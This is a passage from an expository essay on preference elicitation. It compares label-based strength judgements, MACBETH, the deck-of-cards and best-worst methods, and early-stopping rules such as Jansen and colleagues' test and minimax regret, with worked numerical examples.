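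Labelling is slightly faster than with an even split if the person divides each group of nine into one group of five and four single exchanges. The third round then takes only 25 labels and the total falls to 115, the lowest for any pattern. That is still more than the 106 questions that are always enough to rank ten consequences and compare their exchanges directly. A questioner could skip some of the later labels by inferring answers from the ranking and additivity, but the same inferences can also shorten the direct method.

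For longer lists, the worst-case number of label assignments grows as fast as the full cardinal list. With m exchanges and r available labels, it is roughly m²/(2(r − 1)). Since m is about n²/2, this is roughly n⁴/(8(r − 1)), which is of order n⁴ for any fixed r. With five available labels, ten consequences can take 275 assignments and twenty can take about 4,600. With even splits, the total is only of order n² log n.

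Label elicitation is therefore most useful as a single round. A typical person's labels would fall between the two patterns in the table. For instance, if the utilities of ten consequences are almost evenly spaced and each of the five labels covers a fifth of the utility scale, the labels apply to 9, 15, 11, 7 and 3 exchanges, from weakest to strongest. The 45 answers then settle 770 of the 990 comparisons.

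### Why labels don't add up along a chain

Efficient sorting skips most of the 45 pairs, but the skipped pairs have no labels. Time elicitation has a formula for the missing times, but labelling has none for the missing labels, because labels indicate only the order of the strengths. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, both with label 1, A over C could have label 1 or any higher label. In the job example, B over C and C over D both have label 1, while B over D has label 2. If label 1 covered all gains up to 0.5, B over D would have label 1 too.

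The top label is an exception. Since A over C has label 3, the highest, and D is worse than C, A over D must also have label 3, so the questioner can skip that question. Jansen and colleagues point out that such inferences are more common with fewer labels, which is one of their reasons for starting the hierarchical version with a short scale.

The questioner could also give every skipped pair the label c. This produces no errors but leaves out all comparisons involving those pairs. If someone ranks ten consequences with 22 questions, at least 23 of the 45 exchanges would have no usable label.

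### MACBETH

MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), a decision analysis method from the early 1990s, already used labels of this kind. A person judges the difference in attractiveness between two options as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme, or says that there is no difference. They can also choose a range, such as "strong or very strong". *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) surveys the mathematics of the method.

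In lecture slides on the method, Bana e Costa (2008) puts the number of judgements for m options between m − 1 and m(m − 1)/2, which is between 9 and 45 for ten options. The minimum is enough to compare each option with the next in the ranking, or one option with all the others, but he recommends a few more as consistency checks.

MACBETH's central rule, that a difference in a higher category must be larger than any difference in a lower one, matches Assumption 5. But MACBETH also requires the differences to be additive. After each judgement, the software checks whether any numerical scale fits all the judgements so far and, if none does, suggests changes. Suppose someone ranks five options from A to E, labels A over B and B over C as strong, and labels C over D and D over E as weak. If the person then labels A over C as strong and C over E as very strong, no scale fits, because those two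 labels make C over E the larger difference, while additivity makes A over C larger.

When the judgements are consistent, MACBETH suggests a scale. Bana e Costa works one out by hand for four options, where the differences between neighbours are very weak, moderate and strong. He first sets them to 1, 3 and 4. The first two add up to 4, the same as the strong difference, but the person called that combined difference moderate, so it must be smaller than the strong one. He raises the strong difference to 5, which gives the options scores of 9, 8, 5 and 0.

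The suggested scale contains more information than the person provided. For the job seeker's three labels, the smallest whole numbers that satisfy the rule are 4, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D. Dividing by 4 puts B at 0.5 and C at 0.25, although their true utilities are 0.4 and 0.1. On this scale, the preference for A over B is as strong as the preference for B over D, and the preference for B over C is as strong as the preference for C over D. The labels left only these two comparisons on the shortened list open.

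MACBETH users can correct this. The software shows how far each score can move while the others stay fixed, and users adjust the scale by comparing differences between scores. They therefore still make the hardest comparisons directly, but only after their labels have determined the easier ones.

### Blank cards and ratios

The deck-of-cards method replaces labels with quantities that can be added. The person arranges cards in order of preference and inserts blank cards between neighbours to show the size of each gap. Analysts originally used it to weight the criteria in a decision. Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2019) describe a version for utilities in *A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together pairwise comparison tables*.

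The gap between two neighbours is one unit, plus one more for each blank card between them. The job seeker would put no cards between D and C, two between C and B, and five between B and A, which makes gaps of 1, 3 and 6 units, or 10 in total. Setting D to 0 and A to 1 makes each unit 0.1 and gives the exact utilities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for D, C, B and A.

Ten consequences need only nine such counts, which with at most 22 questions for the ranking makes at most 31 answers. As in the standard gamble, this saves questions because each answer is a number on a utility scale. The person has to judge that one gap is six times as large as another, and the unit has to be small enough to measure every gap. If the three gaps were 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, an exact answer would take 6, 32 and 59 blank cards.

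Corrente and colleagues also let the person estimate gaps between consequences that aren't neighbours. If there are x blank cards between D and C and y between C and B, there must be x + y + 1 between D and B. A full table for ten consequences has 45 entries and must satisfy 120 such equations, one for each set of three consequences. If it doesn't, a computer program finds the smallest number of entries that must change. In one example with five levels, the person puts 8 cards between the lowest and highest, but the other entries imply 9. Changing that one entry repairs the table, as does making any of two sets of three changes or four sets of five. The program lists these repairs, and the person chooses one.

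The best-worst method uses ratios. Jafar Rezaei introduced it in 2015, mainly for judging how important different criteria are. The person picks the most and least important criteria, then states on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more important the top criterion is than each of the others, and each of the others than the bottom one. For n criteria, this takes 2n − 3 comparisons, according to *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (2023), while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For ten criteria, that is 17 instead of 45.

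Nine exact ratios would determine the relative weights of ten criteria, so the other eight serve as checks. According to *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024), a common way to find the weights is to minimise the largest deviation from the person's answers, and this deviation measures how inconsistent the answers are.

Inconsistent answers can reverse the person's ranking. Suppose someone calls criterion A the best and D the worst, then says that A is twice as important as each of B, C and D, that C is twice as important as D, and that B is nine times as important as D. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of these ratios gives B a slightly higher weight than A. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) calls such a result an ordinal violation and notes that the person then has to revise their answers.

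The method doesn't work directly for the four job offers, because D has a utility of 0, so A's utility can't be a finite multiple of D's. The person would have to compare improvements instead, such as by saying how many times bigger the gain from D to A is than the gain from D to B, which again means comparing two exchanges.

### What finer answers add

Labels and card counts are worth asking for only if they provide more information than the ranking without much extra effort. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Haidinger and colleagues, which found that stating the strength of a preference takes only slightly more effort than stating the preference itself.

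Grillo and Zappalà used simulated people to measure the benefit of recording preference strength. The simulated people ranked three to five alternatives per session and put up to five blank cards between neighbours to show how strongly they preferred one to the next. A statistical model predicted the ranking of all 10 to 50 alternatives from each alternative's scores on several criteria. Across 768 set-ups, their more accurate method ordered an average of 84.6 per cent of pairs correctly with the card counts and 83.5 per cent without them. It identified the best alternative in 50.2 per cent of cases with the counts and 46.9 per cent without.

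These gains are small, but the study measured only how well the counts improve a predicted ranking. It did not measure how well the counts reveal the order of the exchanges, and a ranking alone determines little of that order.

In the simulations with ten alternatives and perfectly accurate answers, raising the maximum from 5 to 50 cards increased the share of alternatives in exactly the right place from 74 to 82 per cent. When the answers contained errors that also grew tenfold, the improvement was not statistically significant. A scale with 45 or 101 labels would likewise help only someone who could distinguish that many strengths of preference.

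Graded answers also help in training AI models. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score an AI model's responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward model trained on which of two responses people preferred with one trained on seven-level judgements of the same responses. On a standard test of picking the better response, the model trained on graded judgements made 282 errors and the other made 433. The graded method learns from the data how large a difference in score each grade represents, rather than assuming the grades are evenly spaced. When the researchers shifted the grades by one level, the results barely changed. On new pairs, the graded model predicted the exact grade 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time.

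## Stopping as soon as the decision is settled

People usually elicit preferences to make a choice, and a single choice rarely depends on all of R1 and R2. For instance, the job seeker's choice between B and an even chance of A or D depends on one comparison and never involves offer C. Jansen and colleagues generalize this idea by testing after each answer whether the decision is settled and stopping as soon as it is.

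### Acts, states and probabilities

In decision theory, an act is something the person can choose, and a state is a way the world might turn out. Each act leads to one consequence in each state. For example, keeping B leads to B whether a coin lands heads or tails, while the gamble leads to A on heads and D on tails. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

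Those probabilities may be uncertain too. Jansen and colleagues therefore work with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution the person considers plausible. If the person knows only that the chance of heads is between 45 and 55 per cent, the credal set contains a distribution for every value in that range. The set has one member when the person knows the probabilities exactly, and contains all distributions when the person knows nothing about them. The questioner takes the credal set as given and asks only about preferences.

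### The test after each answer

An act passes the test if its expected utility is at least as high as every other act's, under every utility function that fits the answers so far and every distribution in the credal set. A linear program can check this by finding, for each rival act, the smallest possible value of the act's expected utility minus the rival's. The act passes if none of these values is negative. When linear inequalities define the credal set, only its corners need to be checked, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

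Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter test based on ranges. An act passes only if its lowest possible expected utility is at least as high as the highest possible expected utility of every rival. This can take many more questions. Suppose a coin decides between A and B in one act and between A and C in another. Once the person has said that B is better than C, the act with B is better under every utility function consistent with that answer. But if A is the best consequence, with a utility of 1, and D is the worst, with a utility of 0, both expected utilities could still be almost anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the ranges overlap. The range test also requires the questioner to know a best and a worst consequence.

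### Why later answers can't overturn the verdict

Jansen and colleagues prove in Proposition 6 that any act that passes either test partway through would also pass it with complete preferences. The proof starts from the fact that the record so far is correct, provided the person satisfies Assumption 1 for response times or Assumptions 4 and 5 for labels. Any utility function that represents the person's complete preferences must therefore also fit the partial record.

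Further answers can only remove utility functions from those that still fit. If an act is at least as good as its rivals under every function in the larger set, it must also be at least as good under every function in the smaller set. The same reasoning covers the range test, because removing functions can narrow a range but never widen it. (The person's true preferences must be consistent. Otherwise no utility function would represent them, and every act would pass the first test trivially.)

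The proposition doesn't work in reverse, because an act that fails now may pass later, once new answers have ruled out the utility functions under which it loses. Jansen and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the rule finds one best act, and warn that it doesn't help someone who wants to find them all. For example, suppose one act always gives B, another always gives C, and the person has said only that B is at least as good as C. The act that gives B is certainly a best act, but the one that gives C may be equally good.

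For the first test, this warning applies only if an answer leaves a tie open, as that one does. Suppose instead that every answer is either a strict preference or an exact indifference, and that an act has just passed. If a rival tied with the act under one remaining utility function u but lost to it under another, v, we could move in a straight line from v to u and slightly beyond. The function we reached would still fit every answer, because a small enough step past u reverses no strict preference, but the rival would beat the act under it, so the act could not have passed. Each rival therefore either ties with the act under all the remaining functions or loses to it under all of them, and the questioner learns the complete list of best acts at once.

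### Four questions for eight consequences

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the rule with eight consequences (a1 to a8), two acts (X1 and X2) and four equally likely states. Eight consequences form 28 pairs, and the full cardinal list has 2,016 questions. The questioner asks only about the pair of consequences that the two acts produce in each state. The person picks the better one and labels the strength of the preference from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest).

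| State | X1 gives | X2 gives | Better | Label | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a8 | a7 | a8 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | a5 | a6 | a6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | a2 | a4 | a4 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | a3 | a1 | a3 | 3 | 18 |

The gains in the last column, which are not in the original example, come from one utility function that fits all the preferences the example specifies. It gives a1 to a8 the values 0, 10, 18, 20, 26, 30, 31 and 40, which the questioner can't see.

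Since each state has a probability of a quarter, the expected utility of X1 minus that of X2 is a quarter of

[u(a8) − u(a7)] − [u(a6) − u(a5)] + [u(a3) − u(a1)] − [u(a4) − u(a2)].

Having a8 instead of a7 has a higher label than having a6 instead of a5, so X1 gains more in state 1 than it loses in state 2. Having a3 instead of a1 has a higher label than having a4 instead of a2, so X1 also gains more in state 4 than it loses in state 3. X1's total gain is therefore larger than its total loss whatever the exact utilities are, so X1 is the better act. With the utilities above, X1 has an expected utility of 23.5 and X2 has 20.25.

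The questioner could have asked directly whether the person prefers X1 or X2. That takes one question, but the person would have to weigh eight consequences and four probabilities at once. Each of the four simpler questions involves only two consequences and no probabilities.

The verdict doesn't require equal probabilities. Suppose the person knows only that the states rank 1, 2, 4, 3 from most to least likely, with ties allowed. X1's gain in state 1 is then both bigger and at least as likely as its loss in state 2, and the same holds for its gain in state 4 and loss in state 3, so X1 still wins under every distribution in the credal set. If the person knew nothing about the probabilities, the credal set would include a distribution in which state 2 is certain, and X1 would lose under that distribution.

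Jansen and colleagues also describe a variant with response times of 0.3, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 seconds for states 1 to 4. Two of these times violate Assumption 1 because they conflict with the stated preferences. The person ranks a8 and a7 faster than a4 and a2, so moving from a7 to a8 should be the bigger improvement, but in the stated preferences it is the smaller one. The conclusion still holds because it doesn't depend on comparing those two exchanges.

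### Learning from earlier respondents

With two acts, the questioner can find relevant pairs by going through the states. Jansen and colleagues point out that this method doesn't obviously extend to three or more acts. They add a third act, X3, which gives a1, a4, a6 and a7 in states 1 to 4. X3 has the same consequences as X2 in a different order, so the two acts have equal expected utility when the states are equally likely. The same four questions would still settle the decision, but a questioner who doesn't notice this needs another way to choose pairs.

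If earlier respondents had similar preferences, their answers can help the questioner choose which pairs to ask about first. In the simplest method, the questioner counts how many earlier respondents ranked each pair in a given direction and starts with the pairs on which they agreed most. Predictable answers reveal little about the ranking, but one plausible advantage of this order is that it avoids pairs the person can't rank, which give the linear program no information.

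Jansen and colleagues tested this only on simulated respondents. Over 100 runs, when a computer presented the pairs in random order, it took a median of 14 pairs to settle the choice among the three acts. When the computer used the rankings of 100 simulated earlier respondents as a guide, the median fell to 12. The improvement was small partly because the simulated person could rank all but three of the 28 pairs, so even a random pair usually yielded a ranking.

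They then simulated a population with two groups, one of which ranked the consequences in roughly the reverse order of the other. Simple proportions are useless at the start, because respondents split about evenly on each pair. Subgroup discovery, a method for finding groups with unusual patterns in a data set, works better. It finds earlier respondents whose answers match the current person's so far and uses them to predict the next answer. After a few answers, it is fairly clear which group the person belongs to.

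| Simulated population | Random order | Simple proportions | Subgroup discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 14 | 12 | not reported |
| Two opposite groups | 15 | 15 | 11 |

The figures are median numbers of pairs. The conditions favoured guidance because the computer generated the earlier rankings as random variations on the current person's ranking or its reverse. Rankings from real respondents might have little in common with the current person's.

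Even with guidance, the first population needed three times as many questions as the four chosen by hand, probably because the methods predict preferences without considering which acts are available. Jansen and colleagues suggest using the decision rule to choose questions, but they expect an exact calculation to be very hard and leave the idea for future research.

### Accepting a small loss

Sometimes no act passes, however many questions the person answers. Suppose the coin in the job seeker's gamble lands heads with a chance between 45 and 55 per cent. The gamble is then worth between 0.45 and 0.55, and B is worth 0.4, so the gamble is better. But from complete answers about the four offers, the questioner learns only that B is worth less than 0.5. If B were worth 0.49 and the chance of heads were 45 per cent, keeping B would be better, so neither act passes even when the questioner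 knows all of R1 and R2.

The minimax regret rule offers a way to stop anyway. The regret of an act is the utility the person loses by choosing it instead of the best act. Its maximum regret is the largest loss possible given the utilities and probabilities not yet ruled out, and the rule picks the act with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, choosing the gamble loses at most 0.05, when B is worth almost 0.5 and the gamble 0.45. Keeping B can lose up to 0.55, when B is almost worthless and the gamble is worth 0.55. Someone who can accept losing one twentieth of the utility difference between the worst and best offers can take the gamble without answering any more questions.

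Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, used this rule to decide which questions to ask voters. They mainly studied the Borda count, in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the second-last gets one, and so on up the ranking. Their method finds the candidate with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat this candidate by the most points. It then picks the voter and question that could most reduce the rival's possible lead. When the maximum regret reaches zero, the candidate is certain to win, though possibly in a tie.

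They tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots from an Irish election with 12 candidates. The table gives the average number of pairwise questions per voter needed to reach zero regret.

| Method | Sushi | Irish election |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen to reduce regret | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| Questions chosen to reveal most about the rankings | 20.64 | 31.82 |
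| Random questions | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Sorting every voter's full ranking | 25 | 33 |

Questions that revealed the most about voters' rankings were no better than random ones for finding the winner. Some methods for individual decisions similarly choose questions for how much they reveal about preferences. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), for example, each question cuts through the centre of the set of preferences still possible. Such cuts shrink the set quickly, but the voting results suggest they can waste questions when the aim is a single choice.

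Accepting some regret saved many more questions. In the Irish election, the regret-based method took 5.82 questions per voter to cut the maximum regret to 18 per cent of its initial value, while asking random questions took 24.03.

These voters ranked the options for other purposes, and a computer looked up their answers, so nobody made mistakes or got tired. The savings also depended on voters having similar preferences. When Lu and Boutilier generated almost random rankings, the method needed nearly all of each ranking. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) also studies how few questions can identify a winner, using questions that ask voters to name their next-best candidate.

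### Options described by several attributes

Jansen and colleagues' rule treats each consequence as a separate object. If the options differ in known attributes, such as pay and hours, an answer about two options can also apply to others.

*Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013, first presented in 1997) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of scores on several attributes. The questioner knows the scores but not the weights. A computer first removes every option that some other option beats on all attributes. The person then states how much one attribute matters relative to another, which lets the computer merge the two into one and remove more options. This continues until the person is happy with the remaining list.

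The computer chooses to merge the two attributes that rank the remaining options most differently. In 500 simulated problems, the first merger chosen this way removed on average 89 per cent as many options as the best possible merger, compared with 65 per cent for a random one.

Ha and Haddawy applied the method to 1,022 strategies for managing deep venous thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The attributes were death, pulmonary embolism (a clot that reaches the lungs), bleeding and cost. Removing strategies that were worse on every attribute left 91. Asking for the relative weight of bleeding and embolism cut the list to 25, and asking for the weight of those two relative to death cut it to 4. Ha and Haddawy present this as a success without asking about cost, but they add in a footnote that the answers had already determined all the weights, so the computer could have identified the best strategy.

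The weighted sum fails if attributes interact, for instance if long hours matter more to someone with a long commute. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) therefore allows a separate weight for every combination of attributes, which makes 255 weights for eight attributes. Each comparison of two decisions gives a linear inequality between weights, and a statement such as "better pay matters more to me than shorter hours, all else being equal" can give several. The paper's algorithm for finding which decisions beat others under all weights that satisfy these inequalities becomes very slow as the number of weights grows. A linear program could check any one pair of decisions much faster.

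*Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Slowinski, 2007) presents a related method called Generalized Regression with Intensities of Preference (GRIP), part of a family called robust ordinal regression. The person ranks some familiar options and, where they feel sure enough, compares differences between them, overall or on a single attribute. GRIP assumes that values add up across attributes, but the questioner doesn't need to know how much each level of an attribute is worth.

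For example, suppose the person prefers a well-paid job with long hours to a badly paid job with short hours when both are far from home. If values add up across attributes, distance cancels out of the comparison. The person must then have the same preference between two such jobs close to home, even if the questioner never asked about them.

GRIP uses linear programs to determine whether one option is necessarily or possibly at least as good as another. It is necessarily at least as good if this holds under every value function that fits the answers, and possibly at least as good if this holds under at least one. GRIP draws the same distinction for comparisons of differences. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) describes an earlier version that uses only rankings.

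Each new answer can add necessary conclusions but never remove any, for the same reason that later answers can't overturn a verdict under Proposition 6. A questioner who wants only one best option can therefore stop once some option is necessarily at least as good as all the others.

Figueira and colleagues compare GRIP with the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method in which the person compares every pair of options on each attribute and every pair of attributes. For ten options and five attributes, that takes 5 × 45 + 10 = 235 questions. GRIP has no required number of questions, but without any answers it can identify a necessary preference for one option over another only when the first is at least as good as the second on every attribute.

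### When stopping early fails

A questioner who stops early has few answers to check against one another. In the example with eight consequences, suppose the person accidentally picks a1 over a3 and still gives this preference a label of 3. X1 then appears to lose more in state 4 than it gains in state 1, and it also loses in states 2 and 3, so the test selects X2. The four questions involve eight different consequences, so the wrong answer can't contradict any of the others. Proposition 6 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the answers are correct.

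When two acts have nearly equal expected utilities, the questioner has to rule out every utility function that would reverse their order, which may require numerical questions as well as complete knowledge of R1 and R2. Choosing the wrong act loses little expected utility, so it makes sense to stop once the maximum regret is small. However, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that minimax regret methods give no advance limit on the number of questions this takes.

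A long list of acts can make the decision as demanding as measuring utility. Suppose the job seeker can choose any whole percentage t from 0 to 100. The chosen act gives B with probability t, A with probability (1 − t²)/2, and D otherwise. If B is worth b, the expected utility is tb + (1 − t²)/2, which is highest when t is as close as possible to b. Choosing the best of these 101 acts therefore means finding the utility of B to the nearest per cent. Complete answers about R1 and R2 would narrow the best t only to between 0 and 50 per cent.

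Even this choice is easy if a small loss is acceptable. The regret from choosing t is at most (b − t)²/2. A single comparison can show that b is below 0.5, and the regret from choosing 25 per cent is then at most about 0.03. Choosing from a long list of acts is also easy if each act leads to one consequence with certainty, because the questioner only has to find the best consequence, which takes n − 1 ordinal questions.

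Early stopping is least useful when the questioner doesn't yet know what the person will have to decide. Transitivity can't settle any of the 24 pairs left over after the four questions about eight consequences, because no two of the four pairs share a consequence. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* likewise notes that a regret guarantee for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas a good estimate of the person's utilities does.

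For someone who faces many decisions about the same consequences, full elicitation can therefore take fewer questions overall. With eight strictly ranked consequences, sorting takes at most 16 questions and Lambert's method at most 45 more, for a total of 61. If each new decision took four new questions, sixteen decisions would take 64. In practice, some earlier answers would help with later decisions, so it would take more than sixteen decisions for full elicitation to save questions.

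When the questions don't serve a particular decision, the questioner needs another rule for when to stop. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) offers two rules for sorting options into categories. The questioner can stop after a number of questions the person agreed to beforehand, or when the estimated accuracy for the remaining options reaches a target.
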